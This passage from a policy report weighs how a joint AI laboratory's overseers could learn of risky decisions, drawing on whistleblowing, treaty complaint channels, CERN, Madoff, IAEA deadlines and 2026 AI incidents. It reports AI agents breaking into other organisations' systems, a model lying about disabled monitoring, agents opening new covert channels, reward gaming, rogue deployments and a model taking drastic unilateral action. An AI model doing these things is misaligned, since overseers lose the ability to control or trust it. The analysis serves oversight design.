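Employees expose a substantial share of the corporate frauds that come to light, even though companies have dismissed or sidelined many people who reported fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought about 17 per cent of the cases to light, compared with about 10 per cent for auditors and about 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, resigning under pressure or being given significantly different duties.

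Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim part of the money recovered, and this applies to much of health care because public insurance pays for it. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the health-care frauds in the study and only 14 per cent of the others. The Senate's AI bill offers no such reward. A joint laboratory could pay one, but the council might then find warnings less believable, because an engineer would have less to lose by giving them.

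The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asks its members about frauds they have investigated. Its 2024 report covers 1,921 cases in which people defrauded their own employers. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of the cases, and about half of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered roughly 22 per cent of all cases. Every other method uncovered far fewer cases than tips did, including internal audit, a kind of patrol, which uncovered 14 per cent.

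Both sets of figures leave out the frauds that nobody discovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later paper by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look for old problems. The paper bases its estimate on a comparison of how much fraud emerged at these companies and at others. If employees expose 17 per cent of the frauds that come to light, they expose only about 6 per cent of all frauds.

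That figure may still be too optimistic for the joint laboratory. Someone who reports fraud can usually point to false accounts and a broken law, whereas the engineer would be reporting her own judgement about a risk, which might be wrong. But many AI researchers chose their work because they worry about safety, and may be readier to speak than an accountant would be. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026 letter asking for slower development. Wang puts the number at 1,386 and guesses that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at the frontier companies. However, signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is much safer than reporting one's own manager.

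### AI systems that report misconduct

The laboratory's own AI systems could also provide warnings. A system that helps write configuration files would have access to each change as it happened and, unlike staff, would not risk a career or residence permit by reporting a problem.

Some AI systems have already tried to report wrongdoing without being asked. In tests described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, engineers gave the model access to a command line, told it to take initiative, and showed it evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. It frequently took drastic action, such as locking the users out of the system or emailing journalists and the police. In one scenario it wrote to American regulators about faked results from a drug trial. Anthropic warned that the model could take such action mistakenly if its users gave it incomplete or misleading information.

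How often AI agents report misconduct to outsiders depends heavily on the setting. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues staged various kinds of misconduct for AI agents and found that the rate of such reports varied widely between model families. The rate rose substantially when the instructions encouraged the agent to act morally, and fell when the agent had a more complicated task, or more tools and a detailed procedure. An agent working on a real training run would usually have a complicated task and a detailed procedure, so the council could not count on a spontaneous warning.

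The council could instead require the laboratory to instruct its AI systems to report certain changes. But the research leads would control those instructions and much of the training unless inspectors checked them. The systems might also fail to report when the council most needed them to. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* mentions two cases in which OpenAI's models disabled monitoring systems during a task, and in one of them GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together on the Hugging Face attack. If a model has the wrong goals, its copies probably share them, so a thousand copies may be no more likely than one to report the problem. A model from another developer would be a more independent informant.

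False reports are a further difficulty. Suppose the laboratory makes 400 changes to its safety plans each year, 4 of them dangerous, and an AI system reports 3 of those 4. If it also wrongly reports 5 per cent of the harmless changes, it will send about 20 false reports, and only about one report in eight will be right. Inspectors who can read 40 changes a year could still check all 23 reports. Checking would be much harder if the system also watched what other AI agents do. If those agents took a million harmless actions a year and the system wrongly reported one in a thousand, the inspectors would receive a thousand false reports.

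People make false reports too, by mistake or because they want to stop the project, and a member government could encourage one of its nationals to invent a complaint. With an AI system, somebody could also plant false evidence where the system will read it. The system's reports should therefore go to the inspectors and include the file that prompted them, and the run should not stop until a person has looked at that file.

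## Warnings from affected outsiders, rival experts and other states

An engineer or an AI system inside the joint laboratory can direct the inspectors to a file, but outsiders would rarely know that the file existed. They would have to rely on evidence available outside the laboratory, such as harm from an escaped system, published research, electricity use or what former staff say.

### When victims can act as monitors

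Some treaties rely on inspectors, while others rely on victims to complain. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, explains the difference with two factors. The first is whether victims can easily monitor compliance, which requires them to notice the effect of a violation and be able to tell who caused it. An exporter whose goods face an illegal tariff knows both. A fishing crew may see its catch shrink without knowing whose boats took too much, and nobody feels the ozone layer getting thinner. The second factor is whether the victims' own government wants to protect them.

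In world trade, companies harmed by violations can detect them and usually have their governments' support, so they report the violations to their governments, which bring the complaints. Victims of torture also know what happened and who did it, but the violator is often their own government, so they depend on campaign groups to report the abuse abroad. Governments pay for central inspection when they want protection but cannot easily see violations, as with nuclear weapons. A country that secretly builds a nuclear bomb harms nobody until it tests or uses it, and South Africa kept its nuclear work out of public view for about twenty years. In much of environmental law, victims cannot easily trace violations and governments have mixed interests, so campaign groups do most of the monitoring.

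Dai supports the theory with short accounts of a handful of treaties, which fit it fairly well but hardly test it. She is also trying to explain which systems governments tend to set up, which may not be the ones that catch the most violations.

Training choices at a joint laboratory resemble the secret bomb because they have no identifiable victim until the model escapes or the laboratory releases it. When the research leads remove the two test stops, nobody outside is worse off yet, and nobody ever will be if the model turns out to be harmless. Hugging Face could disclose the July 2026 break-in because OpenAI's agents had entered its own servers. Other victims, like the hospital in the earlier example, might never learn who was responsible.

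The member governments would also have mixed interests, because they want the model but their citizens would share the danger. On Dai's account, they might then pay for too little inspection and leave the rest to campaign groups, whose monitoring she considers the least systematic. These groups depend partly on publicity, and a deleted line in a configuration file would give them nothing as striking to show as Greenpeace's film of a Soviet ship firing a harpoon over one of its boats.

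### Complaints about World Bank projects

Governments have sometimes given affected people a formal way to complain. The World Bank created its Inspection Panel in 1993, after protests over the Sardar Sarovar dam in India and an independent review that criticised the Bank's treatment of the people the dam would displace. Two or more people in a project's area can complain that they have suffered harm, or are likely to, because Bank staff broke the Bank's policies. The Panel recommends whether to investigate, and the Bank's board, which represents the member governments, approves or refuses. The Panel cannot stop a project or award compensation.

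In its first three decades the Panel received roughly 170 complaints, very few for a bank that has financed thousands of projects, and investigated about a quarter of them. Some victims had probably never heard of the Panel, and others may have feared reprisals. During the 1990s, under pressure from borrowing countries, the board also turned down several investigations the Panel had recommended. The board clarified the rules in 1999 and has nearly always approved the investigations the Panel recommends since then.

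In October 1994, Nepali residents and campaigners made the first complaint to the World Bank's Inspection Panel, objecting to a planned hydroelectric dam, Arun III, before it had caused any harm. The Panel investigated, the Bank's new president ordered a separate review, and the Bank withdrew from the project in August 1995. People could object this early because the plans showed whose land the dam and its access road would affect.

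Workers on a road in Uganda funded by the World Bank had already sexually abused girls who lived nearby when residents complained in December 2014. The Bank cancelled its funding a year later. Nobody could have made that complaint when the Bank approved the road, because the plans did not show how the workers would behave. A plan for training an AI model gives outsiders even less warning, because it does not show who the model will affect.

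### Citizen submissions in North America

The United States, Canada and Mexico set up a similar channel in the environmental side agreement to NAFTA, their 1994 free trade agreement. People and organisations in the three countries can assert that any of the three governments, not only their own, is failing to enforce its environmental laws. The staff of the Commission for Environmental Cooperation (CEC) may ask that government to respond. They may then recommend a "factual record", an investigative report that reaches no verdict and carries no penalty. Under the original agreement, two of the three environment ministers had to approve each record.

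Raustiala (2004), in *Police Patrols & Fire Alarms in the NAAEC*, argues that alarms suit environmental law because the information is widely scattered. People who fish in a river notice dirty water without anyone paying them to look. He expects alarms to work badly where only a few people hold the information, or where violators can move or hide the evidence. Fire departments can wait for calls, but police patrol because criminals, unlike fires, run away. Few people see the plan for a training run, so alarms suit it poorly on the first count. Evidence is harder to hide if the laboratory cannot alter its logs, but only someone with access to the logs could use them.

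He doubts that the governments chose this system because it was efficient. American environmental groups could have helped to defeat NAFTA in Congress, so the Clinton administration gave them a complaint procedure, and Canada and Mexico accepted it to get the trade deal. Once the agreement was in force, the governments tried to narrow the procedure. Outsiders who wanted the right to complain about a joint laboratory would likewise have most influence before the founding treaty was ratified, and could expect the members to try to weaken that right later.

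People have rarely used the procedure. CEC's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) counts 117 submissions between 1994 and the end of 2025, fewer than four a year for a continent of some 500 million people. Of these, 80 passed the initial check, and the staff had published 30 factual records. A review by the Environmental Law Institute, published as CEC's *Submissions on Enforcement Matters* (2023), found that 11 of the 28 submissions filed from 1995 to 2000 had led to a factual record, compared with only 2 of the 14 filed from 2013 to 2018, although two more of those were still open. Raustiala suggests that a weak remedy discourages people from complaining. But use can pick up again, and the web page CEC's *Submissions on Enforcement Matters* lists 11 new submissions in 2026 by early November.

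The ministers have also become slower. From 1996 to 2004 they took about five months on average to decide on a recommendation, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Member Scholars Write to EPA Concerning Slow Consideration of Citizen Environmental Complaints*. In November 2025, slides titled *CEC's Submissions on Enforcement Matters* listed seven cases awaiting the ministers' instructions. The oldest, about the Maya Train, a railway through the forests of south-eastern Mexico, had been waiting since April 2023. Trains began running on part of the line that December. When the staff published a factual record on Mexico's protection of the vaquita, a small porpoise, in August 2025, fewer than ten vaquitas were left.

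Some complaints seem to have helped. After a complaint about a pier beside a coral reef at Cozumel, Mexico protected the reef and the developers scaled the project down. In Tijuana, an American owner had abandoned a metal recycling plant with about 6,000 tonnes of lead slag. Residents and campaigners complained in 1998, and campaigners and both governments, working together, finished cleaning up the site in 2009. The CEC counts both cases among its successes, but it is hard to know what would have happened without the factual records.

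Under both the Inspection Panel and the North American procedure, governments decide whether an investigation goes ahead, even when they would prefer not to have one. A joint laboratory's council would likewise decide whether to investigate outsiders' complaints that it had approved a reckless run.

### The dispute over CERN's collider

Outside experts can object to a plan before it harms anyone, provided they know enough about it. The best-known case concerns CERN, a laboratory that governments own together. In March 2008, Walter Wagner, who had worked in radiation safety, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN switched on about six months later. They feared that the collisions would create tiny black holes that might settle inside the Earth and gradually consume it. They also worried about strangelets, hypothetical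 particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves.

Their warning about black holes had some basis in physics. In 2001 physicists had calculated that the collider might produce them if space has extra dimensions of a certain kind. Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed this radiation.

CERN's first safety review, published in 2003, dismissed the danger from black holes mainly on the grounds that they would evaporate. Physicists also pointed out that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at higher energies than CERN's collisions for billions of years without destroying it. Critics made the good point that a black hole created by a cosmic ray would keep moving at close to the speed of light and pass straight through the Earth, whereas a head-on collision between two beams can leave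 one slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold.

A second group set up by CERN reported in June 2008. It drew on work by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If such black holes could destroy the Earth soon enough to matter, they would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be very old. This argument works even if Hawking radiation does not exist. The critics were therefore almost certainly wrong, but their objections helped produce a much better safety case.

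No court ruled on the physics. The judge in Hawaii dismissed the case in September 2008, holding that American environmental law did not apply because the United States had paid for only a small part of the collider and did not control it. In 2010 an appeals court held that the plaintiffs had shown only a speculative fear. The European Court of Human Rights had already refused an emergency order in a separate case. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected another complaint in 2010 because the complainant had not coherently explained how the collider would destroy the Earth, and it held that the scale of the feared harm did not remove that requirement.

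*The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the law professor Eric Johnson, examines why judges found the dispute over CERN's collider so hard. CERN has immunity in the courts of its member states, and courts elsewhere have little power over it. Even a judge who could hear the case would need expert witnesses, and most people who understood the physics belonged to a profession whose members wanted the collider to run. Courts normally weigh the harm from acting against the harm from waiting, but this method breaks down when one harm is the end of the world, because even a tiny probability of it seems to outweigh everything else.

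Johnson thinks that judges could still have usefully asked, without settling the physics, how often the theory behind the safety case had changed, whether the reviewers had made mistakes, and whether the reviewers had a stake in the answer. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 review worked at CERN. Outside physicists endorsed the review, but they worked in the same field. Delegates who cannot read a configuration file could ask the same questions about a joint laboratory's safety case.

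*Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, gives a mathematical reason to ask them. If *A* is the event that a safety argument is sound and *X* is the disaster, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a laboratory puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The council thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the laboratory's argument contains a serious mistake and that, if it does, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of one in 10 million, a hundred times the laboratory's figure, and accounts for almost all of the total. But this reasoning applies to every claim of extreme safety, so the council cannot use it to decide which critics to believe. It is more useful as a reason to commission a second argument that does not rely on the first one's assumptions,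 as CERN did.

On 19 September 2008, nine days after the first beam circulated, a faulty electrical connection between two of the collider's magnets failed. Tonnes of helium escaped, and the machine was out of action for more than a year. The failure had nothing to do with black holes. Critics could argue about that risk because the theory was public, but they had no way of inspecting the wiring.

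### The warnings about Madoff

Harry Markopolos correctly warned the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about Bernard Madoff, a New York fund manager, but his warnings made almost no difference. His employer, a Boston investment firm, had asked him to work out how Madoff earned such steady returns. Madoff claimed to buy shares in large companies and use options to limit his losses. Markopolos concluded that this strategy could not produce those returns, and that the market did not have enough suitable options for a fund of that size. He took his analysis to the SEC in May 2000 and went back several times. A memo he sent in 2005 listed about thirty warning signs, including that Madoff had reported only seven losing months in more than fourteen years.

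Madoff confessed in December 2008. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about him since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. The mostly inexperienced staff accepted answers from Madoff that made little sense. They discounted Markopolos partly because he was neither an investor nor an employee of Madoff's, and some suspected he wanted a reward. In 2006 Madoff gave the investigators his account number at the central depository for American shares, but they never asked the depository what the account contained. The account held tens of millions of dollars' worth of the relevant shares, while his clients' statements implied billions.

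An overseer who always trusted the respected institution over the outsider would have been right about CERN and wrong about Madoff. Judging the outsiders' motives would not have helped much more. Markopolos, who was right, worked for a competitor and may have hoped for a reward, whereas Wagner and Sancho, who were wrong, had no obvious financial interest in stopping the collider. The SEC treated Markopolos's motives as a reason not to check his claims, although a rival's motive is a reason to check them.

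The more useful difference is how easily someone could check the claims. Anyone at the SEC could have checked the claim about Madoff by writing to the depository, even without understanding options, but there was no such simple check for the black-hole claim. At a joint laboratory, a claim that a run went ahead without its two test stops is like the one about Madoff, because the logs would show whether it was true. A claim that a new training method will produce a deceptive model is closer to the one about black holes.

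The council could therefore ask outside critics for at least one fact that its inspectors can check quickly. Suppose it receives 50 outside warnings a year and only one is right. If the laboratory stopped work for five days over each, it would lose 250 days. If the inspectors could dismiss 45 of them from the logs while work continued, it would lose 25. But this rule favours complaints about broken procedures over complaints about dangers that nobody yet knows how to demonstrate. For those, the council could turn to the office of paid objectors described earlier. In a 2000 paper on whether an experiment could destroy the Earth, the physicist Francesco Calogero proposed something similar, a "red team" of experts whose job is to argue that the experiment is dangerous.

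These are only two cases, and both are famous because they are extreme. Most outside warnings about a laboratory would probably be partly right, and therefore harder to judge.

Outside AI experts would also have less information than the collider's critics had. CERN had published the energy of its beams years in advance, and the relevant physics was in journals. A secretive laboratory would not publish its training methods or test results. Rival experts could criticise the general approach, or test a model after its release, but they could not know that this training run no longer stopped for tests.

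### What other states, suppliers and rivals could see

Governments outside the project would have reason to watch it, since they would share the risks without having a vote. They could use its electricity consumption to estimate how much computation goes into training. If a data centre draws 140 megawatts and each chip, with its cooling, needs 1.4 kilowatts, it has about 100,000 chips. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total over 100 days is about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a third of the threshold at which Forethought's plan would place members' own training under oversight. The estimate would be wrong if the chips were more efficient than the observer assumed, or if many of them were serving users instead of training a model.

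A pause for testing might appear as a drop in power use, but large training runs stop so often that an outside observer would have little hope of noticing that two such pauses were missing. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models (2024) counts 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, or between eight and nine a day, most of them unexpected. The report also describes the data centre's power use swinging by tens of megawatts as thousands of chips started or stopped together. The laboratory could also keep the chips busy with other work during a test.

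Chip suppliers know how many chips the laboratory has ordered and when they will arrive, often long before a training run starts. But they do not know what the laboratory will train, and they would risk losing a very large customer by complaining. Suppliers could design chips to reveal more. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, so that inspectors can later check whether the developer trained the model as it claims. Inspectors would still have to examine the chips, so this would help a patrol more than an alarm.

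Staff who change jobs carry knowledge to rival laboratories. A researcher who left during the planning stage might know that the leads were impatient with testing, but what she knew would soon be out of date, and repeating it could break her confidentiality agreement. Rivals can also learn from noticing who has stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists no longer published work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. He was right that a secret project existed, but he could not tell from the lack of papers how safely it was run.

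Intelligence agencies could see the most, because a spy or hacker might obtain the training plan itself, including the change that removed the test stops. But a government with this information would have good reasons to keep quiet. A warning could expose its source, and the government might prefer to use the stolen methods in its own project. States that rely on less secret means often learn of an accident only after it has happened. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radioactive dust from Chernobyl two days after the reactor exploded, and the Soviet Union admitted the accident that evening.

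A rival also benefits if the laboratory stops work, whether or not the warning is true. In the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments accused Iraq of seeking uranium in Africa. The International Atomic Energy Agency obtained documents that supposedly showed a sale by Niger and concluded that they were forgeries. Its director general told the Security Council so on 7 March, and the invasion began less than two weeks later. Inspectors with their own access could expose a false alarm but could not make governments act on the correction. Rivals might also say too little, since a laboratory that skips the same tests would hardly want to draw attention to the practice.

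A rival would gain less by exaggerating if the power to pause work belonged only to the inspectors, as suggested earlier for complaints from member governments. Even so, before release, these outsiders could mostly offer information about the size of the laboratory's work rather than its safeguards.

The table is an inference from these cases and the stages of work described earlier, on the assumption that the laboratory keeps its plans secret.

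| Who might warn the council | Design of the training run | Training | Internal deployment | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | Possible, but few people see the plan | Possible; more engineers see the run | Most potential witnesses | Possible |
| Affected outsiders | None likely | None likely | Only if the system acts outside the laboratory | Likely, but mostly after harm |
| Outside experts | None likely about a particular run | None likely | None likely, unless an incident leaves traces | Likely, because they can test the model |
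| Host governments and power companies | None likely | Size and length of the run only | None likely about safety | None likely |
| Chip suppliers | Size of the order only | None likely | None likely | None likely |
| Rival laboratories | Possible through former staff, but unreliable | Possible through former staff, but out of date | Possible through former staff | Likely, with a motive to exaggerate |
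| Foreign intelligence agencies | Possible, but likely to stay silent | Possible, but likely to stay silent | Possible, but likely to stay silent | Possible, but outsiders can now test the model too |

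## Whether an alarm would come in time

Most possible witnesses would appear only once staff were using the model, and even a true warning is useless if it comes too late to prevent the harm. The council therefore depends on the usable window, which is the time between a risky decision and the irreversible step, minus the time the council needs to act. An irreversible step is one whose harm nobody can undo, such as losing control of copies of a model.

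If the irreversible step comes *W* days after the decision, and the council needs *R* days to understand a warning, meet and stop the work, the warning must reach the council within *W* − *R* days of the decision. In the story of the missing test stops, the council's next meeting is seven weeks away, so *R* could be as long as 49 days. Even an engineer who wrote to the council on the first day would then be too late to stop anything that became irreversible within those seven weeks.

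### Steps that nobody could reverse

A thief who obtains a model's weights can copy them freely, and the laboratory cannot take them back. Leaks of weaker models have already shown this. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly online. Early in 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a Mistral model. Both leaks seem to have come from people who already had access, and neither model was especially dangerous.

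There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading company's best model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. These cases are good evidence that nobody could recover a stolen model, but we can't infer much from them about how likely such a theft is.

An AI system might also run copies of itself where its developer cannot find them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the broader risk of "rogue deployments", sets of AI agents that run on their own without any person's knowledge or permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at that time, but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring.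 The agents therefore probably could not yet have started an irreversible deployment, one that the company could not find and shut down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

None of the 2026 break-ins is known to have gone that far. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, but the models apparently stayed on OpenAI's computers, where the company could switch them off, though it had trouble finding them all. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work that used the main family of models involved, but on 29 July the company found another version still in use. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents had read 956 secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. Agents that could tamper with such a tool might prevent an alarm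 from going off at all.

The fear with the least direct evidence is that a flawed AI system will help build its successor and pass on the flaw. AI systems already do much of this building. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though people still controlled the research. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If each model helps train the next, staff may have only a month or two to notice a flaw before it can affect another model.

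A developer can still undo this kind of damage if it notices in time and has kept an earlier version of the model. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was learning to game its rewards (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The damage might become irreversible if a flawed model had also helped write its successor's safety tests, because staff would no longer know which version to trust. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

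OpenAI's report contains a small example of behavior that continued after the fault that allowed it was fixed. Some agents had trained while a fault let them leave messages for one another, and they found another way to do so after OpenAI closed that route. OpenAI later stopped training the model that had led the attack and the models derived from it.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

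The International Atomic Energy Agency sets its deadlines for finding missing nuclear material by estimating how long a state would need to turn the material into parts for a weapon. It calls this the conversion time. It also estimates a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb. The agency's safeguards glossary gives these figures:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
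|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium, as metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, as metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

For metal, the detection goal is longer than the conversion time. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have the parts ready about three weeks before the next one. The agency accepts this partly because more frequent visits would be expensive and partly because it hopes the risk of early discovery will deter states. A detection goal is also useless without access, as in Iran, where most of the missing uranium is of a kind the agency aims to check every month.

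AI developers and governments have nothing as complete as this. The closest equivalent to a significant quantity is a threshold for training computation, such as the 10²⁷ operations in Forethought's plan. But a threshold measures the size of a training run, and a smaller run with better methods may produce a more dangerous model.

Conversion times are easier to estimate for theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Copying it at a billion bits a second would take a little over two hours. If the laboratory limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to a million bits a second, copying would take about 93 days. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to use limits of this general kind. The laboratory can therefore lengthen the conversion time itself, which no state can do with plutonium. However, a traffic limit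 will not stop an employee who walks out with a disk.

For a flawed successor, the closest equivalent is the time until the next model starts training. For copies outside the developer's control, METR has made an informed judgement about robustness but has not given a number of days. Both estimates would need frequent revision, whereas the properties of plutonium do not change. The council would also need the laboratory's private data to make them. METR, which saw such data at Anthropic, said that the company's public risk report of August 2026 "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

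### How long discovery took in 2026

Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during training or testing. The dates of these incidents give a rough idea of how quickly people notice when an AI system goes wrong. Most of the dates come from the companies, but those for the breach of a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, come from government emails that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order.

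| Incident | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July; OpenAI saw its own role on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face found the attack; OpenAI found the cause |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Sent 10 September, read 11 September | 24 September | OpenAI, in a review of old records |
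| Anthropic's first three breaches | April at the earliest | 23–24 July | 27 July, though one organisation took longer to reach | 30 July | Anthropic, in a review of old records |
| Anthropic's fourth breach | January | August | By September | September | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR |
| Google's three breaches | May | By late July | By 18 September | 18 September | Irregular, the testing company, told Google |

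Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems within days, but Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned of its breach from OpenAI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two affected organisations the company had managed to reach had detected anything. A joint laboratory's council could not count on outsiders to warn it, even when the laboratory's systems had broken into theirs.

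But the one attack that a victim did notice led to most of the other discoveries, because that alarm set off several patrols through old records. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts this a day earlier.) On 20 July the companies compared their findings and saw that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start reviewing its records on 23 July. On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular, which had built the tests in question. Irregular informed the AI developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Anthropic's review may well have prompted that, although Irregular could have found the problem by itself. OpenAI also reviewed its past activity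 and found the Medicare breach.

Those patrols were thorough but late, and Anthropic's first one was incomplete. It covered about 141,000 test runs and missed the breach from January, the earliest one known. Anthropic discovered that breach last, in August, about seven months after it happened. It then widened its search to roughly 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity.

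The Medicare breach first appeared in OpenAI's internal records after 54 days, and the Australian government was told 29 days later. OpenAI emailed its warning to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. Security staff confirmed the weakness on the fifth day, and the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard on the ninth. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) appeared on 24 September, two weeks after the email. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". His own government had added more than a week to the delay, though the harm appeared to be minor and officials may not have thought the matter urgent.

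Companies also decided for themselves whether to tell the public. Google confirmed its breaches only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. It said it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all suffered from the same fault at Irregular but told the public separately over seven weeks (Constantin, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, 2026), so anyone who followed the announcements would have seen four unrelated accidents.

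Outside researchers exposed some incidents that companies had kept to themselves or had not found. One group documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made to a German-language coding site since mid-May. OpenAI had known for weeks but had not disclosed the incident because it considered it similar to others it had already described, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Another group, Transluce, found that an agent apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into an American government website, according to Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*.

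OpenAI also had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, one of its internal teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a security tool flagged the agents' activity, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and repaired it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet by another route. OpenAI concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood what the messages meant.

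From the first alert to the start of the attack on Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI had 14 days.

### Fourteen days or six months

These numbers are illustrative, but fairly realistic given the incidents of 2026. Suppose the research leads make a dangerous mistake, and somebody is equally likely to report it on any given day, with an average delay of 60 days. The chance that the council has heard about it after *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/60). Suppose also that inspectors visit every week and have a 30 per cent chance of spotting the mistake each time. The chance that they have found it after *n* visits is 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

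If the irreversible step comes 14 days after the mistake and the council can act instantly, the alarm succeeds 21 per cent of the time. Weekly inspectors, who visit twice in those 14 days, succeed 51 per cent of the time. Monthly inspectors succeed only 14 per cent of the time, because more than half of all 14-day windows contain no monthly visit.

The news took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office, so the council could plausibly need ten days to act. That would leave only four usable days, and the alarm's chance would fall to about 6 per cent. The weekly inspectors' chance would fall to about 17 per cent, because a visit would fall within those four days only four times in seven.

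| Usable window | Alarm | Weekly inspection | Monthly inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 6% | 17% | 4% |
| 14 days | 21% | 51% | 14% |
| 180 days | 95% | Over 99% | 88% |
| 180 days, inspectors blind to half of all problem types | 95% | 50% | 44% |

Given 180 days, almost any system works if its inspectors know what to look for. Inspectors who cannot recognise half of all types of problem will never find more than 50 per cent of problems, however often they visit, while the alarm still catches 95 per cent. If these inspectors visit weekly, they do slightly better than the alarm when time is short. Within 28 days they find 38 per cent of problems and the alarm catches 37 per cent, but over longer periods the alarm does better.

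The comparison depends on four assumptions. The calculation measures both detection times from the day of the mistake, although the evidence may take weeks to appear. It treats each visit as an independent 30 per cent chance of finding the mistake, but an inspector who failed to understand a file last week will probably fail again. It assumes the mistake is equally likely on any day between visits, so research leads who wait until the inspectors have left would go undetected for longer than these figures suggest. It also assumes that the council believes every correct report at once.

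The assumption that most favours alarms is that somebody always reports eventually. In the earlier example, there was only a 49 per cent chance that any of the three engineers who knew about the missing test stops would report them. If about half of mistakes are never reported, the chance of an alarm is about 10 per cent within 14 days and never exceeds 49 per cent, however long the window. Over six months, alarms would then do no better than half-blind inspectors.

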